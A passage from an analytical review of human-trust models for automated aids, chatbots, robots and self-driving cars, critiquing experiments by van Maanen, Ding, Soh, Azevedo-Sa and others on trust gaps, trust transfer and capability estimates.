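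The model switches between equations depending on whether the swarm has recently found survivors faster or slower than expected. Williams and colleagues fitted it to each person's first full session and used it to predict trust in the second. They then grouped people by how persistent their trust was after good and bad performance:

| Group | Share of people | Trust dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | similar persistence after good and bad performance |
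| Pessimistic | 32.6% | quick to lose trust, slow to gain it |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | quick to gain trust, slow to lose it |

These shares match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, although 51 took part. Even in the ambivalent group, trust moved almost three times as far when the swarm did worse than expected as when it did better by the same amount. The fitted coefficients for performance were 24.2 and 8.9 respectively.

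Williams and colleagues found smaller maximum errors for the pessimistic and optimistic group models than for the individual models. They suggest that the individual models fitted quirks of the first session that did not recur in the second. This is plausible, but the comparison favours small groups. The worst error among four people will usually be smaller than the worst among 49, even if the model is no better.

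In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) followed 53 people over five sessions, with two days between sessions. In each session, participants looked for soldiers in 30 images. For each image, they gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation, and then gave a final answer. They rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7 before the first image and after every ten. As feedback the next day, one group received scores for themselves and the AI, another saw explanations of six cases, and a third saw only a ranking of participants.

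The best model was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no splits. With ten predictors, it accounted for 64.9 per cent of the variance in held-out ratings. Adding running totals of past events and dropping some predictors raised this to 70.4 per cent. But participant number was one of the predictors, so the test mostly measures how well the model fills in missing ratings from people whose other ratings it was trained on, and a new person's ratings would be harder to predict.

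Fer and colleagues also removed predictors one at a time from a version that explained 69.9 per cent of the variance. Removing the person's initial trust rating lowered that figure by 18 percentage points, while removing the running difference between the AI's errors and the participant's raised it by half a point. Only one group had received the error scores, which limits what the second result shows about performance feedback. Still, the initial rating, given before the first image, was much more useful for predicting later trust than any measure of the AI's performance.

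### Running a model backwards

An equation that converts performance into trust can also convert trust into performance. This could help when nobody checks a system's results but its operators keep rating it. Take the rule

trust = 0.6 × previous trust + 0.4 × performance.

If trust falls from 0.70 to 0.58, previous trust accounts for 0.42 of the new value. Performance, which has a weight of 0.4, must account for the other 0.16, so performance was 0.16 / 0.4, or 0.40.

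This calculation magnifies small errors in the ratings. If the latest rating is off by 0.05, the performance estimate is off by 0.05 / 0.4, or 0.125. For someone whose trust changes more slowly, with a weight of 0.05 on performance, the same error would shift the estimate by 1.0, the full length of the scale. In Lee and Moray's equation, rounding a rating to the nearest whole number can change the implied performance by eight percentage points. The analyst also has to know whether there was a fault.

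Random errors matter less over many tasks. Adding up the rule over *n* tasks gives

average performance = average trust + 1.5 × (final trust − initial trust) / *n*.

If each rating has an independent error of about 0.05, the average over 100 tasks has an error of about 0.005. But averaging does not reduce errors that always go in the same direction. If an operator rates everything 0.1 too high, the performance estimate will also be 0.1 too high, however many ratings there are.

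Differences between people cause errors of this kind. In Guo and Yang's model, the same settled trust of 0.62 can imply very different success rates:

| Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.39 |

An analyst needs to know the person's weights to choose between these rows. No choice of weights would help much for the four disbelievers in their data, because their trust stayed near the bottom of the scale even with drones that were right at least 70 per cent of the time.

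Even one person's weights can vary with the situation. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a memory test with an automated aid and asked them to rate their trust in it on a 100-point scale after each of 40 trials. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 points on average when the person had already chosen the right answer, and by 1.9 when it corrected a mistake. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 points if the person had the right answer and kept it, and by 5.0 if the person switched to the wrong one. An analyst who inferred the quality of advice from changes in trust would therefore get different estimates for equally good advice, unless they also had the person's answers.

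First impressions are another problem for the 0.6 rule, which gives a person's initial trust less than 1 per cent of its original weight after ten tasks. Fer and colleagues found that initial trust still predicted ratings in later sessions, so two people who start with different levels of trust and watch the same system may keep giving different ratings long after the rule predicts they will agree.

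An analyst who reverses the fitted equation to estimate performance from trust can also get the direction of change wrong. For Williams and colleagues' pessimistic group, the coefficients for performance are negative, so the equation predicts slightly lower trust when performance improves, as long as the swarm stays on one side of expectations. The analyst would then read a rise in trust as a decline in performance.

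Averages over many people are more informative than individual ratings. In the memory test, average final trust rose with the aid's accuracy, from 56.6 for an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time to 73.8 for one at 80 per cent and 81.6 for one at 90 per cent. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 15 to 26 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random user of the 90 per cent aid would give a higher rating than a random user of the 80 per cent aid only about 63 per cent of the time.

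Dekarske and colleagues found a similar pattern with 80 people who searched a grid alongside agents that reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the targets they found. Average trust rose with the agent's capability, but capability alone explained only 18 to 20 per cent of the variance in individual ratings. The order in which people met the agents also mattered. A time-series model fitted to people who met a different agent on each trial did slightly worse than a simple regression when applied to people who met the agents in long blocks.

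These studies scored their models on how closely the predictions matched people's trust ratings or choices about whom to rely on. None tested whether a fitted model could predict the system's success. An error of 0.072 in predicting trust therefore doesn't measure how far the model's predictions would be from the drones' success rate.

Fitting the models also required a record of the system's performance, and anyone who has that record can compute a success rate directly. Running a model backwards, to estimate performance from reported trust, would be useful mainly if someone had checked results for a while and then stopped. It would work only if people kept reacting in the same way and noticed the system's mistakes. If operators overlook half of the system's errors, the calculation can at best recover the performance they think they saw.

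Harder tasks make this worse, because Guo and Yang assume that the system's reliability never changes, and none of the other models described here includes the difficulty of the next task. Like the baggage aid's overall tally, an estimate inferred from ratings will therefore fall only after the system fails on harder tasks, and only once operators have lowered their ratings in response.

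## Experiments that run both models on the same task

Van Maanen's group tested the ideas behind its support system in two experiments. The first compared how well the Beta model and people decided whose answer to rely on. In the second, the difference between a descriptive and a prescriptive model triggered help. Ding and colleagues later calculated a similar difference while people worked with a chatbot.

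### Predicting the next button

Van Dongen and van Maanen told students that a software company wanted to test its pattern-learning software before using it on naval ships. On each trial, the student predicted which of three buttons was correct, saw the software's prediction and gave a final answer. The correct buttons followed a repeating pattern of five, partly scrambled so that nobody could master it. The researchers scripted the software's predictions to be right about 70 per cent of the time. Forty-three students each did two runs of 101 trials.

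In a larger analysis of the same kind of task, with 79 students, 40 made their own prediction before seeing the aid's. After each run, they estimated how often they and the aid had been right. Their average estimate was 63 per cent for the aid, 7 points too low, and 48.5 per cent for themselves, 4 points too low. By the second run they no longer significantly underestimated themselves, but they still underestimated the aid by 8 points. They were also more willing to blame temporary or uncontrollable causes for their own mistakes than for the aid's.

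These two errors largely cancel when a student chooses between the two predictions. The students thought the aid was 14.5 points better than they were, and the true difference was about 17.5 points. Anyone who believes either figure, and has no other clue about the current trial, should follow the aid whenever the two predictions differ. The students followed it 52 per cent of the time. Van Maanen calls this less reliance than their trust would predict, since they rated the aid 30 per cent more reliable than themselves. Even 30 per cent more reliance on the aid would have been too little. Most of the loss therefore came from how students acted on their trust, rather than from errors in their trust estimates. Students relied on themselves more if they found their own reasoning easier to understand than the aid's, and less if they felt responsible for the result. Together with the difference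 in trust, these factors explained 38 per cent of the variance in reliance.

The other 39 students saw the aid's prediction first and rated their own reliability at 63.1 per cent. Van Maanen found this surprising, but these students made only one prediction and could use the aid's advice in it, so they may have been rating a joint answer as their own.

To compare people with the Beta model, van Maanen ran the model on the recorded trials of the 43 students. The model counted successes and failures separately for the student and the aid. When their predictions differed, it chose the one from whichever had the higher estimated success rate. The comparison covers only the trials on which exactly one of the two predictions was right, about 48 in each run, because the choice between them affects the result only on those trials.

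| Who or what chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Student | 58.65% |
| Beta model | 66.38% |
| Fixed rule: always follow the aid | 65.81% |

The model's lead over the students was statistically significant and came to nearly four trials per run. But the last row, which van Maanen reports without treating it as a competitor, shows that always relying on the aid, with no model, did almost as well. The Beta model beat that rule by 0.57 percentage points, or about one extra correct choice in every four runs. Van Maanen argues that relying only on the aid cannot be optimal, because the students were right on a third of these trials. A perfect chooser could therefore beat the rule, but the Beta model hardly did. *Closed-Loop Adaptive Decision Support Based on Automated Trust Assessment* (van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen, 2007) reports accuracy across all the trials as 66 per cent for the students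 and 70 per cent for the model. The aid had also been set to 70 per cent accuracy.

The model could not do much better than the fixed rule because its two estimates measure who has been right more often, not who is right this time. It can beat the rule only by switching to a student who is predicting better than the aid. If results were roughly normally distributed across runs, students predicted better than the aid in only about one run in ten. In the other runs, the best the model could do was identify the aid as the better predictor and keep following it.

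Van Maanen also tried a second layer, which used the same kind of count to choose between the student's and the model's decisions about whom to rely on. On trials where exactly one of those decisions was right, the model was right 59.15 per cent of the time and the second layer 59.80 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.81). The students were right on the other 40.85 per cent, but counting past successes did not predict which trials those would be.

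### Using the trust gap to trigger help

In the second experiment, van Maanen and three co-authors ran a descriptive and a prescriptive model side by side and subtracted one from the other:

trust gap = descriptive trust − prescriptive trust.

The descriptive value estimates an operator's trust in the aid and came from the relative trust model, which was fitted to each person in a separate session. The prescriptive value is the level of trust that the aid's results supported. Both values lie between 0 and 1. If the descriptive value is 0.85 and the prescriptive value is 0.70, the gap is +0.15, which indicates over-trust. A negative gap indicates under-trust.

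Eighteen people did the aerial-image task in pairs, again choosing whether to rely on their own answer, their partner's or the aid's. To classify each of the 98 areas, they added up the objects they saw, counting 2 for a tank, 1 for a rebel, −1 for a civilian and −2 for a car. A total of 3 or more meant attack, −3 or less meant help, and anything between meant leave the area alone. In the second half, there were about twice as many objects, all partly transparent, and the aid's accuracy dropped from 80 to 70 per cent.

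Everyone did the task without help and with each of two kinds of support, in an order that varied between pairs. With graphical support, an arrow suggesting a change in reliance appeared beside any adviser whose gap was larger than 0.08 in either direction. With adaptive autonomy, the computer added up the sizes of the three gaps. If the total was 0.20 or less, the person chose whom to rely on. If it was between 0.20 and 0.25, the person had to confirm the choice or the computer would make it. Above 0.25, the computer always chose, picking the adviser with the highest prescriptive trust.

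The threshold of 0.08 was the average gap in a pilot, chosen to make sure that the support would activate. It does not mark the point at which a gap becomes harmful, and it is too small to measure reliably with the data available. If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent interval around its observed success rate takes about 96 tasks to narrow to 0.08 on either side. A whole session had 98 areas, and the aid's accuracy changed three times during it, so many gaps above the threshold could have come from chance in the aid's record. The limits for adaptive autonomy were also tight, since three advisers with average gaps would give a total of 0.24, almost enough for the computer to take over.

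A large total gap need not mean a bad choice, either. Suppose two people face advisers with the same records:

| | Self | Partner | Aid | Total gap | Person would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the record supports | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | | |
| First person's trust | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | aid |
| Second person's trust | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.15 | partner |

The computer takes over from the first person, who trusts everyone too much but would have chosen the best adviser anyway. It leaves the decision to the second person, who chooses the wrong adviser. The arrows would work better for the second person, because the gap for the partner is 0.10, but they would also give the first person three pieces of advice that could not improve the choice.

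Neither kind of support had a detectable effect on performance. The score, 1 minus the average number of points lost per area, averaged 0.872 without support, 0.894 with arrows and 0.870 with adaptive autonomy (*p* = 0.15). Van Maanen had expected support to help more in the difficult half, but found no significant interaction with difficulty (*p* = 0.52). Participants preferred the arrows, giving them a median satisfaction rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 2 for adaptive autonomy.

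A study this small can rule out only large effects. The degrees of freedom in the main test imply that it used complete data from 13 people. Working back from the reported means and test statistic gives these approximate 95 per cent intervals for the change from no support:

| Support | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | +0.022 | −0.006 to +0.050 |
| Adaptive autonomy | −0.003 | −0.030 to +0.025 |

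The upper end for the arrows is a gain of 0.050 points per area, which would remove almost two-fifths of the 0.128 points people lost without support. The data are about as consistent with a useful benefit from the arrows as with no benefit. They are stronger evidence against a benefit from adaptive autonomy, where any gain above 0.025 is unlikely. The result for difficulty is weaker still. Each half has only 49 areas, and comparing the arrows' effect between the halves roughly doubles the margin of error, to about 0.055, so the test could have missed a noticeably larger benefit on hard areas. The hard half also always came second, when people had more practice and were more tired.

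One strong-looking result is no evidence that support helps weaker operators. People who scored worst without support improved most with it, with standardised regression coefficients of −0.76 for arrows and −0.74 for adaptive autonomy. But improvement here means the supported score minus the unsupported score, so anyone who had an unlucky unsupported session would appear to improve. Given the reported spread of scores, the coefficients would be about −0.83 and −0.79 even if scores in the two sessions were unrelated.

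Van Maanen suggests that the trust models may have been too inaccurate, or the choice of adviser too easy. The computer's choices of adviser were not significantly better than the participants', which fits the second explanation, though the study gives no figures for this result. If following the prescriptive model gains little, bringing people's trust into line with it will also gain little, however accurately the descriptive model tracks that trust.

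### A live trust gap for a chatbot

In the button and aerial-image tasks, a correct answer appeared after every decision. For their hiring, financial and legal tasks, Ding and colleagues computed the gap without an answer key. Each participant did two or three tasks of one kind with the chatbot's help. They accepted or rejected each response and rated its reliability and predictability, their own confidence and how critical the task was. The screen showed both trust estimates, the gap and any warnings. An observer sometimes altered participants' prompts without telling them, to introduce flaws, corrections or explanations. The program recorded 144 steps in all.

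The estimate of the user's trust starts from a questionnaire and then depends mainly on how often the user accepts responses. This part uses the same formula as the Beta model, but with acceptances and rejections in place of successes and failures. The program combines this estimate with the ratings, giving the acceptance record a weight of 0.845 and the ratings 0.155. Ding and colleagues chose these weights themselves rather than fitting them to anyone's trust reports. The result is closer to a measure of reliance than of trust. The questionnaire is also scored incorrectly, so people who worry more about privacy or risk start with a higher trust estimate.

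To score the chatbot, the observer labels an event as good or bad and gives it a severity. The program turns the label into three weights that add up to 1, for "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". A bad event of the greatest severity gets about 0.05, 0.50 and 0.44. The program then merges these with the weights from earlier events and divides any conflicting weight between "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" in proportion to their strengths. The final score is the "trustworthy" weight plus half the "undecided" weight. One severe flaw lowers the starting score of 0.925 to about 0.73. The score stays the same if the chatbot makes a mistake of its own and the observer does not label it.

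In one legal session, a first flaw lowered the chatbot's score to 0.730, and the user's estimated trust then rose to 0.876. A second flaw cut the score to 0.492, which widened the gap to +0.384, and the user's trust dropped to 0.650 on the next step. The program updates the chatbot's score before the user sees the flawed response, so the user could not have reacted sooner, although the pattern resembles severe over-trust followed by a correction.

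Across all sessions, the user's estimated trust did not change after 16 of 25 drops in the chatbot's score. Warnings alone left estimated trust unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. Corrections narrowed the gap between estimated trust and the chatbot's score in all six cases of over-trust, but mostly because the program counts a correction as good evidence and raises the score. Estimated trust also rose in three of those cases. A smaller gap therefore does not show that the user had become more careful.

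Ding and colleagues set a lower threshold where they judged the stakes to be higher: 0.06 for legal work, 0.07 for financial work and 0.08 for hiring. They wanted the program to react most readily in legal work, but it reacted least readily there. The gap exceeded the threshold on 64 per cent of legal steps, 69 per cent of hiring steps and 82 per cent of financial steps. Applying the same threshold to all three shows why:

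| Threshold | Hiring | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 93.9% | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.08 | 69.4% | 77.8% | 54.0% |
| 0.15 | 55.1% | 57.8% | 36.0% |
| 0.30 | 8.2% | 11.1% | 8.0% |

Gaps were smaller in legal work than in hiring. The legal threshold would have to drop to about 0.04 to trigger as often as the hiring threshold does at 0.08. The size of a typical gap depends on the starting values, which events the observer labels and how readily people accept responses. All of these can differ between tasks, so a gap of 0.08 can mean different things in different tasks.

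Ding and colleagues propose setting the trigger by the usual spread of gaps in each task or by the uncertainty of the estimates. The first option would make trigger rates comparable, but it could flag far too many or too few steps. A rule that flags the largest fifth of gaps will flag a fifth of steps even if every user is well calibrated, and no more than a fifth even if every user badly over-trusts the system. The second option is more promising because it would trigger less readily when there is little evidence. However, it would need a record of checked results, because an observer's labels are not enough to estimate how uncertain the chatbot's success rate is.

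### Is the trust gap the right target?

Some researchers object to trust calibration as a target because it mixes the user's behaviour with the system's accuracy. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, point out that many studies class accepting a correct prediction as proper trust and accepting a wrong one as over-trust, though the user may have behaved identically both times. If a system is right 90 per cent of the time, these studies would class someone who always follows it as over-trusting on one task in ten, even if that person had no way of telling which predictions were wrong.

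The trust gap has a similar problem. Suppose an operator's trust in the baggage aid is 0.70 and a faulty update lowers the aid's success rate from 0.80 to 0.50. The gap moves from −0.10 to +0.20, so the operator goes from under-trusting to over-trusting the aid even though their trust has not changed. A researcher who saw only the gap could not tell whether to retrain the operator or repair the aid.

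Ahn and colleagues prefer to measure the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first answer towards the system's:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (system's answer − first answer).

If a person first says 40 per cent, sees the system say 60 and settles on 55, the weight given to the advice is 0.75. A weight above 1 means the person went beyond the advice, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. In two experiments, 1,511 people used this kind of scale to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Showing them the true outcome after each case raised the average weight they gave to the system's advice but hardly improved their accuracy. They also became more likely to overshoot the advice or move away from it, and both led to larger errors. Ahn and colleagues could trace this because they measured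 behaviour separately from accuracy.

The reply is that a target for trust has to take accuracy into account. A weight of 0.75 is the same whether the advice was excellent or terrible, so by itself it cannot show whether people should rely on the system more or less. When the faulty update makes the baggage aid worse, the operator's unchanged trust becomes dangerous, and a warning would be justified. Ahn and colleagues accept much of this. They chose the weight of advice to suit their research question, credit trust calibration with defining the ideal state of collaboration, and recommend using both measures. Their complaint about single decisions applies less to van Maanen's gap, which compares trust with a record of many results, so one unlucky choice does not get someone classed as over-trusting.

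Keeping the two trust estimates alongside the gap would answer most of the objection, since the confusion arises only when someone discards the estimates. Ding and colleagues also want the program to keep the evidence behind each estimate, so that it can identify which estimate caused a discrepancy. Even then, van Maanen's experiment gives a reason not to treat a small gap as the goal, because people can have large gaps and still choose the best adviser. A support system should therefore also check whether correcting the gap would change the decision.

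*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* objects more broadly that calibration assumes somebody can say what a correct output is and that the goals and options are already settled. In its example, a hiker in fog follows an AI tool's correct advice about which path is shorter, is caught in a storm on a path without shelter, and falls. The hiker was right to trust the tool's estimate of distance, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. Ziyang Guo and colleagues built a formal basis for trust calibration from statistical decision theory in 2024, but the paper argues that this does not answer the objection, because their framework works only once the options and the value of each outcome are known.

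That answer limits the trust gap to tasks whose answers can be checked, but the gap is still meaningful for those tasks. The button task has a correct answer on every trial, so trust can be compared with accuracy. "Is this the right legal strategy?" may have no answer that anyone could check, and a single trustworthiness score for a legal chatbot doesn't show that. But legal work also includes questions that can be checked, such as whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the point at issue. A lawyer's trust in the chatbot's citations could be compared with a checked record of those citations, even if its advice on strategy can't be checked.

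## Experiments on robots and cars with tasks of different difficulty

Most of the trust models described so far make the same prediction whether the next task is easy or hard. That is a serious limitation for a household robot or a self-driving car, because users never see it attempt every task they might give it. Someone who has watched a robot pick up a bottle has to guess whether it can also pick up a glass or cross a crowded room. Researchers use the term "trust transfer" for a change in how much someone trusts a system on one task after seeing it perform another.

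### How trust spreads between tasks

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) measured trust transfer in 32 people in two settings. In one, a real robot picked up objects such as a lemon or a glass cup, or moved around a room resembling a studio apartment. In the other, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and rode in a simulated self-driving car as it parked or drove through junctions and roundabouts.

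Each setting had 12 tasks, which participants sorted by category and difficulty. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their trust that the robot could do each of three tasks. Next they watched it either succeed at or fail both of two tasks of the same category and difficulty, and rated the three tasks again. Soh and colleagues scripted every success and failure, so the ratings can't be compared with a real success rate.

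Similarity between tasks strongly affected how much trust transferred. After the household demonstrations, trust in a task of the same category differed from trust in the demonstrated task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other category. Some trust still transferred between categories. For example, after a robot failed to grasp a lemon, people also trusted it slightly less to navigate.

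After people had seen the car succeed at a task, their trust carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. Their trust in the car on an easier task differed from their trust in it on the demonstrated task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for household tasks, but the averages they print (2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones) show the opposite, probably because the text swaps the two numbers. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant. Only about 16 people in each setting saw failures, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

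Participants' scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstrations, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in tasks of the other category. An overall trust score may therefore mostly reflect the kind of task a person has just watched.

### Predicting trust in an unfamiliar task

Soh and colleagues built three kinds of model to predict these ratings. Each represents a task by its description, such as "Pick and place a glass cup". A standard language tool converts each word into 50 numbers, giving similar numbers to words with similar uses, and the model averages each of the 50 across the words in the description.

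The Gaussian-process model assumes that people update their trust by Bayes' rule. It gives each task a hidden score, which it converts into trust between 0 and 1, and assumes that similar tasks have correlated scores. It reduces each task description to three numbers and sets the correlation between the scores of two tasks a distance *d* apart to exp(−*d*²), which is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. Seeing the robot pick up a lemon can therefore greatly change predicted trust in picking up an apple but barely change predicted trust in crossing a room.

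This correlation is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why trust transfers more easily to easier tasks. One version of the model therefore adds imaginary past successes and failures so that hard tasks can start with lower trust, much like the imaginary tasks in the Beta model's prior. The neural model does not assume Bayes' rule and learns from the data how people update their trust. The hybrid model uses Bayes' rule but adds a learned correction.

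The table gives each model's mean absolute error in predicting trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, for people or tasks not used to fit the model.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Gaussian process with imaginary results | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
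| Basic Gaussian process | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| One trust value for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Trust that never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

The hybrid model's error was about one step on the seven-point scale. For new people in the driving setting, the basic Gaussian process, which relies on task similarity alone, did no better than a single trust value for all tasks. Adding the imaginary results lowered the error from 0.208 to 0.176, which suggests that people's initial views of difficulty matter too.

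A task's wording can be a poor guide to its difficulty. Soh and colleagues gave a fitted model a history in which the robot had avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon. The model predicted trust of 0.61 for picking up a banana and 0.81 for following a path, which seem sensible, but also 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". The wording resembles that of tasks the robot had done, and the model has no information about distance or physics. Its predictions of trust are therefore not reliable forecasts of whether the robot will succeed.

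### From trust ratings to decisions

Accurately predicting someone's trust rating may not be enough to predict whether they will rely on the robot. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala et al., 2019), 400 people played an online game with a simulated drone. In each round, players could let the drone choose where to go or give up three points to choose for it. They first saw the results of five rounds in which the drone searched for targets in different weather. They then made the same choice for mapping and firefighting, without seeing any results.

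Among the half of players who believed that a robot was choosing the drone's destinations, overall trust was not enough to predict who would delegate. A model that also used people's estimates of the drone's capability and risk tolerance fitted their decisions much better, by 82 points on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. This criterion only ranks models, so it does not measure how often a prediction based on trust alone would have been wrong.

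Players' own risk preferences help explain the gap. Players who preferred riskier options were more willing than cautious players to delegate to a drone they thought tended to take risks. The other half of the players, who believed that another person was choosing the destinations, reported more trust than the first half but did not delegate significantly more often.

Xie and colleagues also asked players whether each mission would succeed. The answers for the search task could have shown how well people forecast the drone's performance, but the paper does not report how accurate they were. The answers for the mapping and firefighting tasks could not be checked because the drone never carried out those missions.

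### Trust as a comparison of capability and difficulty

Soh's models have to infer difficulty from trust ratings and the wording of tasks. The capability-interval model in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) instead includes difficulty in its equation. It describes a task by how much of each capability the task requires, on a scale from 0 to 1. A driving task might require 0.6 for sensing and 0.4 for processing.

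The system also has a level of each capability. The observer does not know this level but believes that it lies between a lower limit *ℓ* and an upper limit *u*, with every value in between equally likely. Trust is the probability that the system will succeed, given this belief.

If a system's capability is *c* and the task requires *r*, the model gives a chance of success of

[1 / (1 + exp(β(*r* − *c*)))]^ζ.

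The parameter β sets how sharply the chance falls as the requirement rises past the capability. Raising ζ lowers the chance for every task. When ζ is 1 and the capability equals the requirement, the chance is one half. The model calculates trust by averaging this chance over all capabilities between *ℓ* and *u*. If a task requires several capabilities, the model calculates a value for each and multiplies the values.

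The descriptive version fits β and ζ to people's trust ratings. The prescriptive version, for a robot judging a person or another robot, makes β so large that success is certain when capability exceeds the requirement and impossible when it falls short. Trust is then 1 for any requirement up to *ℓ*, 0 for any requirement from *u* upwards, and in between

trust = (*u* − *r*) / (*u* − *ℓ*).

The limits start at 0 and 1 and move after each result:

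| Result | Requirement below *ℓ* | Requirement between *ℓ* and *u* | Requirement above *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | no change | *ℓ* rises to *r* | *u* rises to *r* |
| Failure | *ℓ* falls to *r* | *u* falls to *r* | no change |

If a robot succeeds at a task of difficulty 0.4 and then fails at one of difficulty 0.8, its capability must lie between 0.4 and 0.8. Three-quarters of that interval is above 0.5, so trust in the robot for a task of difficulty 0.5 is 0.75. The next table compares the prescriptive version with a more gradual one (β = 10, ζ = 1) and with a plain success count.

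| Difficulty of next task | Prescriptive version | Gradual version | Success count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The Beta model with a uniform prior also gives 0.50 for every task, since (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.50. All these methods use the same two results, but the capability-interval model can give more detailed forecasts because it assumes that a system that succeeds at a hard task will also succeed at easier ones. If that always holds, and every capability was equally likely at the start, the prescriptive forecasts exactly match those from Bayes' rule.

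### When results don't fit the interval

Real systems sometimes fail at easy tasks after succeeding at harder ones, and the interval then gives poor estimates of trust. If the robot in the example next fails at a task of difficulty 0.3, the lower limit falls to 0.3, which reduces trust at 0.5 from 0.75 to 0.60. But trust at 0.3, where the robot has just failed, is still 1. If the robot fails at 0.3 again, the upper limit also falls to 0.3, and trust in every harder task drops to 0, even though the robot has already succeeded at 0.4.

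The interval also does not reflect repeated results, so a hundred successes at difficulty 0.4 move the lower limit no further than one does. The Beta model, by contrast, counts every result but does not account for difficulty.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues offer another way to set the limits when the record is long. They calculate the success rate at each level of difficulty, then choose the limits that bring the trust line as close as possible to those rates. A robot that succeeds 75 per cent of the time at difficulty 0.5 and 25 per cent at 0.7 again gets an interval from 0.4 to 0.8. Here, however, the interval describes a robot whose success rate falls gradually as tasks get harder, so more results would not narrow it. The method also gives the same forecast whether the 75 per cent comes from four tasks or four hundred.

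Tasks that require several capabilities cause a further problem, because a failure may be due to only one of them. Suppose a car with no record fails at a simple junction in thick fog, a task that requires 0.8 for sensing but only 0.2 for processing. The step-by-step update lowers both upper limits, so trust falls to 0 for any task that requires more than 0.2 for processing. But poor sensing is the more likely cause, and under the same starting assumptions, Bayes' rule would only lower the probability that the car's processing reaches 0.5 from 0.50 to 0.48.

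### Testing the model on people's trust

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the descriptive version on 284 people online. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of four driving tasks and rated how much sensing and processing each one required. They then watched short videos of a simulated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks. After each video, they rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the car to do the fourth.

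The new model's mean absolute error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was 11 per cent lower than the error of Soh's Gaussian-process model (0.220) and 30 per cent lower than that of a model similar to OPTIMo (0.280), which keeps one trust value for all tasks. On the seven-point scale, the new model's average error was a little over one step, about a seventh of a step less than that of Soh's model.

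This small advantage may come from the models' inputs rather than their equations. The capability-interval model used each participant's own ratings of the tasks, while Soh's model had only the task descriptions, so it received the same input for two people who disagreed about how demanding a task was. A fairer comparison would give both models the ratings and include Soh's hybrid model, which had a 17 per cent lower error than the basic Gaussian process for new people in Soh's driving experiment.

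The scores also measure only how well the models predict stated trust. Nobody compared the predictions with the success rate of a real or simulated car.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues checked the prescriptive version only in a simulation. They gave an agent two fixed capabilities and a series of random tasks. The agent was likely to succeed at a task if both of the task's requirements were within its capabilities, and unlikely to otherwise. As the number of tasks grew, the estimated limits got closer to the agent's true capabilities. This confirms that the method can recover capabilities when results follow the pattern it assumes, but real robots' results may not.

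### Whose idea of difficulty?

People seem to reason the way the model assumes. For example, one participant in Soh's experiment doubted that the robot could follow a moving object because it had failed at the easier task of getting round a stationary one. Whether the assumption also holds for machines depends on who decides which tasks are hard.

If an analyst ranks tasks by how often similar machines fail at them, success at a hard task is good evidence of success at an easier one. People's ratings of difficulty are a less reliable guide. A gripper that can lift a heavy box may drop a lemon, and language models fail at some tasks that people find easy. Soh and colleagues also found that people disagree about difficulty. Their participants sorted tasks into the same easier and harder groups, but only some thought a lemon was harder to pick up than a glass cup.

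Disagreements like this can change the model's forecast considerably. Suppose a car parks successfully and then fails to merge into traffic. Anna rates parking at 0.4 and merging at 0.8, while Ben rates them the other way round. Both rate a roundabout at 0.6. The prescriptive version calculates trust in the car at the roundabout as follows:

| Ratings used | Order of results | Interval | Trust at the roundabout |
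|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | parks, then fails to merge | 0.4–0.8 | 0.50 |
| Ben's | parks, then fails to merge | 0.4–1.0 | 0.67 |
| Ben's | fails to merge, then parks | 0.0–0.8 | 0.25 |

The car has the same chance of getting through the roundabout in every row. Anna's and Ben's ratings are the right inputs for predicting how far each of them will trust the car. An analyst who wants to predict what the car will do needs ratings that match its pattern of failures, and has to test them against its results.

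### Using capability estimates to assign tasks

Later work by some of the same researchers used the prescriptive version to divide work between a human and a robot. Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, give each task to whichever of them has the higher expected profit:

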